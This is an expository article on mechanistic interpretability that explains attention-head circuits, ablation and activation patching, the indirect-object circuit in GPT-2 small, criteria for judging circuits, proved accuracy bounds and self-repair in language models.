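# Explaining what every component of a neural circuit does: what a full input-output account requires and why few exist

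## Attention heads, circuits and the experiments used to study them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network, change some of them and observe how the output changes. They have to work this way because nobody writes the procedures that a network follows. Developers design a training process that sets the network's parameters, of which current language models have billions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares the work to reverse-engineering an engine. Researchers split the network into components, propose a description of what each one does, and then test the descriptions.

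Researchers have found components that matter for many behaviours in language models. Descriptions of what those components do are rarer and usually much less precise. Often they consist of a name and a sentence about the component's function, with no statement of which inputs the sentence covers or how much of the component's output it leaves out.

### The transformer and its residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at every position, produces a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

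Between the input and the logits, each position has a running vector, a list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. A standard layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP:

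$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. It can transform the information at a position, but only attention heads can move information between positions.

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every head and every MLP. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a given head added to the logit for "Mary". This calculation requires one approximation, because the network also rescales the vector before each component uses it (layer normalisation). In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this rescaling as close to linear for any fixed input and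 fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

Researchers have done much of their work on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 in all, and its running vector has 768 entries. It is tiny by current standards, which is a large part of its appeal. Researchers usually label a head by its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

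### Where a head attends and what it writes

An attention head works in two steps. Take a destination position $i$, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at some source position $j$, which in these models must be $i$ itself or an earlier one. The head first computes a query vector from the destination and a key vector from each source, and turns their dot products into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

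Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. The head then transforms each source vector, takes the weighted sum and adds it to the residual stream at the destination:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ fixes where the head attends, and they call it the QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$ fixes what the head writes once it attends somewhere, and they call it the OV circuit. ("Circuit" in these two names means a computation inside one head. The more common sense, a set of components spread over the whole network, comes up below.)

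The split between a head's QK and OV circuits can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues consider a head in a one-layer model that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". The head cannot match the ending to the preposition, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers often found errors of this kind.

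In one sense, the formulas explain a head completely, since they give its exact output for any input. But when Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the OV circuit of a one-layer model to see how each token in the vocabulary affects each possible next token, they got a table of about 2.5 billion entries for one head. They compare this understanding to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but there are far too many weights for anyone to hold in mind.

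In deeper models, the vector $x_j$ contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs as well as the token, so an earlier component can influence a head through its queries, its keys or the vectors it copies. One can therefore learn little from a late head's weights without knowing what the earlier components add to the residual stream.

### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to trace a behaviour through a language model. It studies a small grammatical task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple rule gives the right answer, which is to choose the name that appears only once. The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

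The main measure of the model's performance was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations other than the names in the sentence. The logit difference excludes those continuations and measures only the choice between the two names.

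That narrowness can also hide things. Suppose an experiment lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount, so that the model now favours "the". The logit difference does not move. Researchers who want to catch such changes use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution $P$ of the intact model with the distribution $Q$ of the altered one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

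The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

### Circuits and ablation

One can draw a network's computation as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues made this definition testable by treating a circuit as a function. They kept the nodes in the circuit, disabled all the others, ran the model and examined the output logits. They searched only the attention heads, leaving the MLPs in place, and found a circuit of 26 heads.

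Disabling a component is called ablation. Variants of ablation differ in what they substitute for the component's output, and the results depend on that choice. A head might, for instance, write "Mary" into the residual stream at the end of the example sentence.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. This is the simplest choice, but zero is an arbitrary value for the rest of the network, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy.

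Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The average preserves what those sentences share, such as that a name belongs in this position, but loses which name it is. They chose not to average over the indirect-object sentences themselves because one name repeats in all of those, and the average would have preserved the information that a name repeats, on which the task depends.

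Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other input, such as the Alice, Bob and Charlie sentence. The replacement is therefore a vector that the head produces on ordinary text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer such replacements partly because they tend to disturb the network less than zeros or averages do.

### Activation patching

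Resample ablation is one form of a more general experiment, activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal value from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard recipe as three runs. The first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the output of every component. The second processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's output overwritten by its stored value from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The usual score is the fraction of the logit difference that the patch restores:

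$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With a clean value of 3, a corrupted value of −3 and a patched value of 0, the score is one half.

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of the second prompt changes which components it finds. Patching "The Colosseum is in" from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds where it handles the language. Neither experiment would find a component that detects only that the sentence states a fact about a location, because both prompts in each pair state one.

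The direction of the copying also affects what the experiment shows. Copying clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which components suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run (noising) shows which ones are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on A and B. If C requires both, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, whereas corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C requires only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting A alone does nothing because B is still intact. Real models contain arrangements of the second kind, in which a later head takes over when researchers remove an earlier one, which is called self-repair.

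Experiments that patch one site at a time are generally poor at detecting interactions of this kind. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised case where the output is a polynomial of degree at most three in the patched values and the connections are affine (linear plus a constant). In that case, patching single sites misses 30% of the dimensions of the possible behaviour with two sites and 71.4% with five. These figures match the share of terms in a cubic polynomial that mix variables, which is three of ten ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$) with two variables and 40 of 56 with five.

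The heads that patching detects depend on how the input is corrupted and how the effect is scored. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the main groups of heads in the indirect-object circuit by patching one head at a time. When they corrupted the input by swapping names and used logit difference as the score, they detected seven of the thirteen heads they were looking for. When they used the probability of the right name as the score, they also missed one of the two heads that make the right answer less likely. Adding random noise to the encoding of the repeated name, instead of swapping names, produced a different set of detections. They suspect that such noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping tokens instead.

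### Path patching and the logit lens

Overwriting a head's output changes the input of everything after it, so an ordinary patch cannot show which route the effect took. The head might influence the answer directly, or only by changing where a later head attends. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes, by replacing the head's output only in the input to one chosen component. They first patched the direct route from each head to the logits and found that only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. They then patched the routes from earlier heads to the queries of those few heads, to learn what determined where the later heads attended, and continued backwards through the model.

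The logit lens needs no intervention. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as though the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B, and the lens may show C entering the top twenty tokens at layer 6 and ranking first by the final layer. Multiplying one head's output by $W_U$ gives that head's direct contribution to every logit.

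The logit lens assumes that intermediate vectors share the format of the final one, which may not be true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a sample text on which the logit lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lens also misses indirect effects, as Sharkey and colleagues observe. If a head contributes only by redirecting the attention of later heads, its output may look like gibberish through the lens.

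### Finding components and explaining them

Work on a circuit has two stages. Localisation finds the components that belong to it, and explanation says what each of them computes.

Programs now do most of the localisation. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts at the output and moves backwards through the graph, patching one edge at a time and deleting the edge if the score changes by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge with only two forward passes and one backward pass. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted values by the gradient of the score. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges they can remove. All of these methods have known faults. ACDC's result depends on the threshold and the order of deletion, and the gradient estimate can be wrong where the network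 is strongly nonlinear. Still, a researcher with a task and a dataset can get a candidate circuit without inspecting any heads.

There is no comparable procedure for explaining what a component does. Sharkey and colleagues describe explanation as a loop in which researchers guess at a component's function, design an experiment to test that guess, and revise it. They note that published papers rarely show this loop and give only the resulting description, and that ACDC and its successors do not automate this step. Agents built on language models have begun to attempt it, but as late as November 2026 Barez and colleagues wrote that the heads and MLP blocks in such circuits are mostly not immediately understandable. For the indirect-object task, a discovery program returns a graph with nodes such as head 9.9. Wang and colleagues had to design separate experiments on that head's attention and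 its OV circuit to learn that it copies names.

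## What a full input-output account of a head would contain

An attention head can remain unexplained even though its formulas give its exact output, because researchers lack a description that is much shorter than the weights and still predicts what the head will do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of interpretability, treats this as a general feature of good explanations, which compress observations by exploiting regularities in them.

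A full input-output account of a head predicts the head's output from its input over a stated range of inputs and includes a measure of the prediction error.

### The size of the lookup tables

If the inputs to a GPT-2 head were tokens without position or context, two tables would describe the head completely, one for its QK circuit and one for its OV circuit. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each table would have about 2.5 billion entries and would take 80 years to read at one entry per second.

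The weights are far more compact than the tables. A head in GPT-2 small has four matrices of 768 by 64 numbers, or 196,608 numbers in total (ignoring a few constants). Together with the embedding and unembedding matrices that all the heads share, these generate both tables. But a reader can learn little from the weights until someone multiplies them out into the tables.

Real inputs also carry positions and context, so the same token can arrive at a head in many different forms. A table covering every sequence of three tokens would need 127 trillion rows. A usable account has to replace the tables with a rule.

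### One label, two different outputs

The shortest rules are labels. A "previous-token head", for example, is a head that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Suppose such a head is at position 3 of a text and gives positions 1, 2 and 3 the scores (0, 4, 0). The share of its attention that goes to the previous token, at position 2, is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^0+e^4+e^0}=\frac{54.6}{56.6}\approx 0.96$$

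Now suppose that in another text, something about the token at position 1 raises its score to 3. The scores become (3, 4, 0), and the previous token's share falls to

$$\frac{e^4}{e^3+e^4+e^0}=\frac{54.6}{75.7}\approx 0.72$$

Position 1 now gets 27% of the attention. The previous token still gets the most, so the label fits both texts.

The outputs are much less alike. Suppose that attending only to position 2 would raise the logit of some word by 1, attending only to position 1 would lower it by 3, and attending only to position 3 would not change it. The head then raises the logit by 0.91 in the first text and lowers it by 0.07 in the second. Predicting an increase of 1 from the label would be nearly right for the first text but would get the sign wrong for the second.

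The same thing happens to the whole output vector. If the three positions supply vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, and the label predicts the vector from position 2 alone, the prediction misses the true output by 4% of that vector's length in the first text and by 39% in the second. Replacing the label with the precise attention pattern from the first text only reduces the error in the second text to 35%. The description still omits the reason that position 1 scored 3.

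### The requirements

Researchers have no agreed standard for a full account. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. One can still work out what an account needs by asking how a prediction based on it could be wrong.

A description of a head must state the range of inputs it covers, because a pattern that holds in one collection of texts may not hold in another. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, a 2018 language model, in which people tried to work out what a direction in the model's activations represented by looking at the texts that activated it most. They arrived at very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. The range can be as narrow as the 15 templates of the indirect-object task or as wide as ordinary web text.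 Researchers have described one head's behavior over web text, where it lowers the logits of words already present in the text (copy suppression).

The account also has to cover which properties of the destination and the source produce a high attention score. It must include the competing positions too, because the softmax divides a fixed total among them, so the head attends somewhere even when the text contains nothing that its description mentions. If a researcher describes a head as attending to repeated names, a full account must also cover where it attends in a sentence with no names, and what it writes in that case.

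Attention patterns do not show what a head writes. Two heads may attend equally to "Mary" while one raises the logit of "Mary" and the other lowers it. The indirect-object circuit contains both kinds of head, and a description based only on the QK circuit would not distinguish them.

The strength of the output also matters because it shows how much a head contributes relative to the others. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect-object task is 3.56, so a head that adds 0.1 has little influence, while one that adds 3 is nearly enough to produce that difference alone. Knowing only that a head favours the right name isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

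A rule that takes residual-stream vectors as its input can ignore where those vectors came from. But researchers describe heads in terms of text, and in a deep model the earlier components connect the text to the vectors. Suppose a head attends to a name because an earlier head has added a signal that the name is a repeat. If the earlier head fails when the two mentions are more than a hundred tokens apart, the later head will fail too. A description that mentions only repeated names will then make wrong predictions about long texts and won't explain why they are wrong.

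Which errors in an account of a head matter depends on the later components that use its output. A later component may respond only to certain directions in the vector the head writes, so an error in a direction that no component responds to is harmless. But even a small error may redirect a later head's attention if it lies in a direction that feeds that head's queries. Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing both what activates a component and what follows from its activation.

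Finally, an account needs a figure for the error left over. Write $h(x)$ for the head's true output on input $x$, $\hat h(x)$ for the output that the description predicts, $\bar h$ for the head's average output, and $D$ for the stated range of inputs. A natural measure is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\lVert h(x)-\hat h(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\lVert h(x)-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

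This is 0 if the description's predictions are all exact, and 1 if they are no better than the constant vector that mean ablation substitutes.

But a low average error can hide large errors on individual texts. If nine in ten texts resemble the first text of the worked example and the tenth resembles the second, the squared error averages less than 2% of the vector's squared length but is 15% on the tenth text. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar problem with whole circuits, which may approximate a model well on average over a dataset but poorly on individual inputs. A full account should therefore include the spread of the error as well as its average.

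A description can also pass a formal test because its terms are too coarse. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm plus a mapping $\tau$ that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They call the mapping consistent if it makes no difference whether one runs the network and then translates, or translates first and then runs the algorithm:

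$$\tau_{\text{out}}(\text{network}(x))=\text{algorithm}(\tau_{\text{in}}(x))$$

Their own experiments use variables that are either 0 or 1, which limits how informative consistency can be. If one such variable records whether the previous token gets the most attention, it equals 1 in both texts of the worked example. A consistent mapping could then treat the two texts as identical and lose the difference between raising a logit by 0.91 and lowering it by 0.07.

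### From labels to proved bounds

Descriptions of heads differ in how many of these requirements they meet. The table below ranks four kinds of description by how much you can predict from them.

| Kind of description | Example | What one can predict from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Previous-token head" | Which position usually gets the most attention | Amounts, exceptions and what the head writes |
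| Role in one task | "Copies the name that appears only once" | The direction of the head's effect on that task | Amounts, and the head's behaviour on other text |
| Quantitative surrogate | A short program that calculates the attention weights | The weights on each input in the range, with a measured error | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Proved bound | "The model is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs" | A limit on failures over the whole range | Inputs outside the range, and the true figure above the bound |

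The higher kinds of description are more useful partly because they are easier to refute. No plausible experiment on the two texts above would contradict the label "previous-token head", but a program that predicted 96% attention in both would be wrong about the second.

Unlike a surrogate's measured error, a proved bound covers every input in the range, including those nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained such bounds for very small transformers. They trained 151 of them, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs was 99.92%.

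The researchers worked out the algorithm in one model and then checked that the same description fitted the rest. The head's attention score depends almost entirely on the source number and rises by an average of 1.236 with each step up, so each number gets about $e^{1.236}\approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number just below it. The OV circuit copies the attended number by raising its logit above all the others. This copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and one of these is the maximum in only about 0.01% of inputs.

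The figure of 3.4 is much more informative than the statement that the head attends to the largest number. If the input contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only 53% of the attention, and the 39s share the rest. Unexplained errors elsewhere in the model are most likely to change the answer in close cases like this one.

Gross and colleagues then compared several ways of proving a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The simplest is to run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The shorter proofs use the description to reduce the number of cases, and they assume that everything outside the description takes whatever value would lower the accuracy most. The researchers call this a pessimal ablation.

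A proof that separates the head's QK and OV circuits from the direct route between input and logits needs only about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% across the models. A shorter proof, which uses more of the description, takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70%. The models are the same in all three cases. The guaranteed accuracy falls because the shorter proofs make a larger allowance for the parts of the computation that the description does not capture.

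The main difficulty is that small unexplained terms compound. Each may have little effect in practice, but if nobody knows how they combine, a proof must assume the worst combination. When the researchers approximated the direct route and bounded the remainder by a crude general method, the guarantee fell to about three inputs in a million. Bounding the same remainder more carefully brought it back up to 63%. A weak bound can therefore come from a crude proof, not only from a poor description.

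These results show why the ranking must take proof length into account. Running the model on every input gives the tightest possible bound but explains nothing, so a tight bound is evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short. Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of operations. Researchers working on other very small networks have tried to combine an explanation's length and remaining error in a single score, using a method called surprise accounting.

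Even a short proof with a tight bound would not give a full account of the head, because these bounds concern only whether the right number has the highest logit. A description could be quite wrong about the vector that the head writes and still support a good bound on accuracy. The method is also hard to extend. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could run the exhaustive proof as a comparison.

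### A head's function and its role

A head's "function" can mean two things. In mathematics, it is the head's whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Biologists use the word more narrowly. They say the heart's function is to pump blood, even though it makes noise just as reliably.

In *Functional analysis* (1975), Cummins explains the narrower use, in which a part has a function only relative to an explanation of something a larger system can do. The heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports food and oxygen. Cummins also considers an assembly line that makes several products, where one of a worker's skills may be irrelevant to one product and be the worker's whole job on another.

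"Role" is a less confusing word for this narrower sense, which describes what circuit researchers find when they study a head on a single task. A head that copies names in the indirect-object task has that role in an explanation of how the model completes such sentences. On computer code or French poetry, it may contribute something else or very little. Learning its role in one task is a real discovery, but it leaves most of the head's mapping undescribed.

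*Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (Craver, 2001) builds on Cummins's analysis and distinguishes three ways of describing what a part does. An isolated description covers only the part and what crosses its boundary, as in "the heart contracts". A contextual description places the part in a larger system, as in "the heart distributes oxygen to the body". A constitutive description explains the part's activity by its components, which for the heart are its muscles.

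Someone can have one of these descriptions without the others. In Craver's example, a person may know that spark plugs produce sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine. Craver holds that a complete description of a part's role includes both its activity in isolation and its context. He adds that in an organised mechanism it matters "where, when, how much, and how often" each part acts.

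For a head, the isolated description covers what triggers its attention, what it writes and how strongly. The context consists of the earlier components that supply its inputs and the later ones that use its output. The constitutive description consists of the QK and OV calculations. Patching experiments mostly reveal the context, because they show which components affect which others. This is one reason circuit papers are often more precise about how heads are connected than about what each one computes.

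Philosophers who hold that science explains by finding mechanisms would object to an input-output rule that had no internal parts. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) summarises their view that a model explains a system's capacities by describing several organised parts that together lead from inputs to outputs. A rule that treated a language model as a single unit would not meet this condition, even if it predicted the model's answers perfectly.

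In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver compares such rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they move. Craver defends the distinction between prediction and explanation on practical grounds, because someone who understands the mechanism can also predict what will happen when the system is changed, even if the change breaks the usual regularity.

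An input-output rule for one head has less of this weakness because the head is itself part of a larger mechanism, but the weakness can still appear on a smaller scale. A second neural network trained to imitate a head's outputs might be very accurate without showing what would happen if a researcher froze the head's attention and changed only the vectors it copies. A description that predicts the attention weights and the written vector separately would also predict the result of that change.

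### What an account may leave out

One objection to a full account is that explanations are useful because they omit things. Craver concedes much of this. *When mechanistic models explain* places descriptions of mechanisms on a continuum from sketches, which have gaps, to an ideally complete description that includes every relevant part and activity. Craver writes that a complete description would be too unwieldy for prediction and control, and that people could not hold it in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver rejects the idea that more detail always makes an explanation better.

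Other philosophers argue that the right amount of detail depends on what the explanation is for. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, observes that scientists stop taking mechanisms apart when they reach components considered unproblematic in their discipline. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene on the network, and they think the best division for controlling a model's outputs may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

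*Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* defends a stronger version of the objection, that a psychological model can be complete without any mapping onto the brain if it is accurate about its own domain and explains what happens there. By analogy, "choose the name that appears only once" might be a complete theory of how GPT-2 small behaves on indirect-object sentences, even though it doesn't mention heads. That seems reasonable for a theory of behaviour, but such a theory doesn't explain what head 9.9 computes.

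None of these arguments counts against a full account as defined here, since such an account is meant to be much shorter than the weights and must therefore leave things out. Researchers must, however, state each omission and measure its effect, which is difficult when the wording is vague. Craver warns that "filler terms" such as "encode", "inhibit" and "process" are harmless as placeholders but create an illusion of understanding once people forget that they stand for something unknown. Descriptions of attention heads contain many such verbs, including "tracks", "moves" and "handles".

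It is often easier to measure how much an omitted detail matters in a neural network than in an organism, because researchers can remove any part of the calculation and run the network again. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the QK circuit that depends on a number's position in the input, the models' average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Their statement that the head ignores the order of the numbers is therefore a simplification, but the detail it omits has almost no effect on average accuracy on this task.

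How much error is acceptable still depends on the purpose. The difference between 96% and 72% in the worked example doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know which position gets the most attention, but it may change the model's answer if someone replaces the head with a simpler rule.

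## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality: tests of which components belong

Researchers who publish a circuit usually test whether they have picked the right components. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Most later tests are variants of these.

All three criteria use the same measurement, the average logit difference over indirect-object sentences $X$ when a circuit $C$ runs alone, with every head outside it mean-ablated:

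$$F(C)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[f(C(X);X)\big]$$

Here $f(C(X);X)$ is the logit difference on one sentence. For the whole model $M$, the average $F(M)$ is 3.56.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the model when run alone, meaning that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. The gap is 0.46 for the 26-head indirect-object circuit, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the model's, not how well the circuit does the task. Two heads in the circuit lower the logit of the right name. When Wang and colleagues removed both, the circuit's logit difference rose to 4.07, which is 0.51 higher than the whole model's. The smaller circuit does the task better than the model, but this excess lowers its faithfulness just as a shortfall would.

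A good score is also easier to get than it looks. The formula compares averages, so errors in opposite directions on different sentences cancel out. The MLPs keep running in every test, and when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The 87% therefore depends on much computation that the circuit leaves out.

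A more serious problem is that a much smaller circuit can be just as faithful. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit from 13 of the 26 heads, and its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation, so they needed another test to show what was wrong with it.

### Completeness

Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that run in parallel and share no components. The model gives the right answer if either of them does (a logical OR). Say each gives a logit difference of 3 alone, and the two together also give 3. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit, since $F(C_1)=F(M)=3$, but has missed $C_2$.

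The omission shows up when one removes $C_1$ from both sides of the comparison. The researcher's circuit is now empty and scores about 0. The model still has $C_2$ and scores 3. Wang and colleagues turned this into a general criterion. A circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its components, the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

is small. In other words, the circuit and the model must still agree after the same damage to both.

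Checking every subset of a circuit this size is impractical. Twenty-six heads have $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and testing each one means running both the reduced circuit and the reduced model over a set of sentences. At one second per subset, this would take about two years, and a circuit of 50 heads would take about 36 million years.

Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets. They tested ten random ones, and they also removed whole classes of heads at once, such as all the heads that copy names. The incompleteness scores were small in both cases. They then searched for a $K$ with a high score, building it one head at a time and adding whichever of ten randomly drawn candidates raised the score most. This produced scores of up to 3.09, which is most of the model's original logit difference.

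So the circuit is incomplete, but the search gives little idea of what is missing. The damaging subsets mix heads from different classes. One contains two heads that copy names, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token. Wang and colleagues could not explain why removing these heads affects the circuit and the model differently.

The simpler 13-head circuit did worse on the easier tests, which removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, because the model kept working after removals that broke the circuit. Under the greedy search, though, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. The larger circuit's 13 extra heads made it match the model under random and whole-class removals, but not under the worst removals the search found.

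### Minimality

The whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself, since both scores are then exactly zero. Minimality rules out this kind of answer. A circuit is minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, there is some set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which

$$\big|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

is large. That is, each component must make a difference at least once some of the others have gone.

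The choice of $K$ handles redundancy. In the OR example, removing a component of $C_1$ from the full circuit changes nothing, because $C_2$ still gives the answer. If $K$ is all of $C_2$, the same removal destroys the behaviour, so every component of $C_1$ and, by the same argument, of $C_2$ belongs in the circuit.

Minimality is much easier to establish than completeness, because one favourable $K$ per component is enough. Wang and colleagues found a set for each of the 26 heads and reported that every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value. The effects vary widely. With two related heads already removed, removing head 0.1 as well lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, the best reported sets give a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion has no threshold, so whether an effect of 0.04 is enough to include a head is a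 matter of judgement.

### Self-repair

The indirect-object circuit contains redundancy much like that of the OR example. Its three Name Mover Heads copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues removed all three at once to check for others they had missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their output and made up most of the loss.

They added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. The selection was partly arbitrary, since they kept any head that was outside the existing classes and had an effect above 2%. The two heads that normally lower the right name's logit also changed, and one began to raise it. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these two heads account for 39% of the repair.

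In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) again measured how backup heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are removed. The removal lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs during the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads' response is therefore a cause of the repair.

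Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network, which favours networks that still work when parts are missing. But dropout cannot be the general explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. For layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

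Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and after the removal of a single head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested heads in several families of models. They compared a head's direct effect on the right token's logit with the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

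If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this for many heads in the later layers. The restoration was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that an average is a poor guide to any one case. Sometimes the model did better without the head. The network did not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token heads or induction heads, though this was only an informal observation.

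Part of the effect has nothing to do with other heads or MLPs. Before the final logits, the network divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network usually shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything left is amplified:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

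Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

They also traced some self-repair to neurons in the MLPs that partly cancel the output of earlier heads. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

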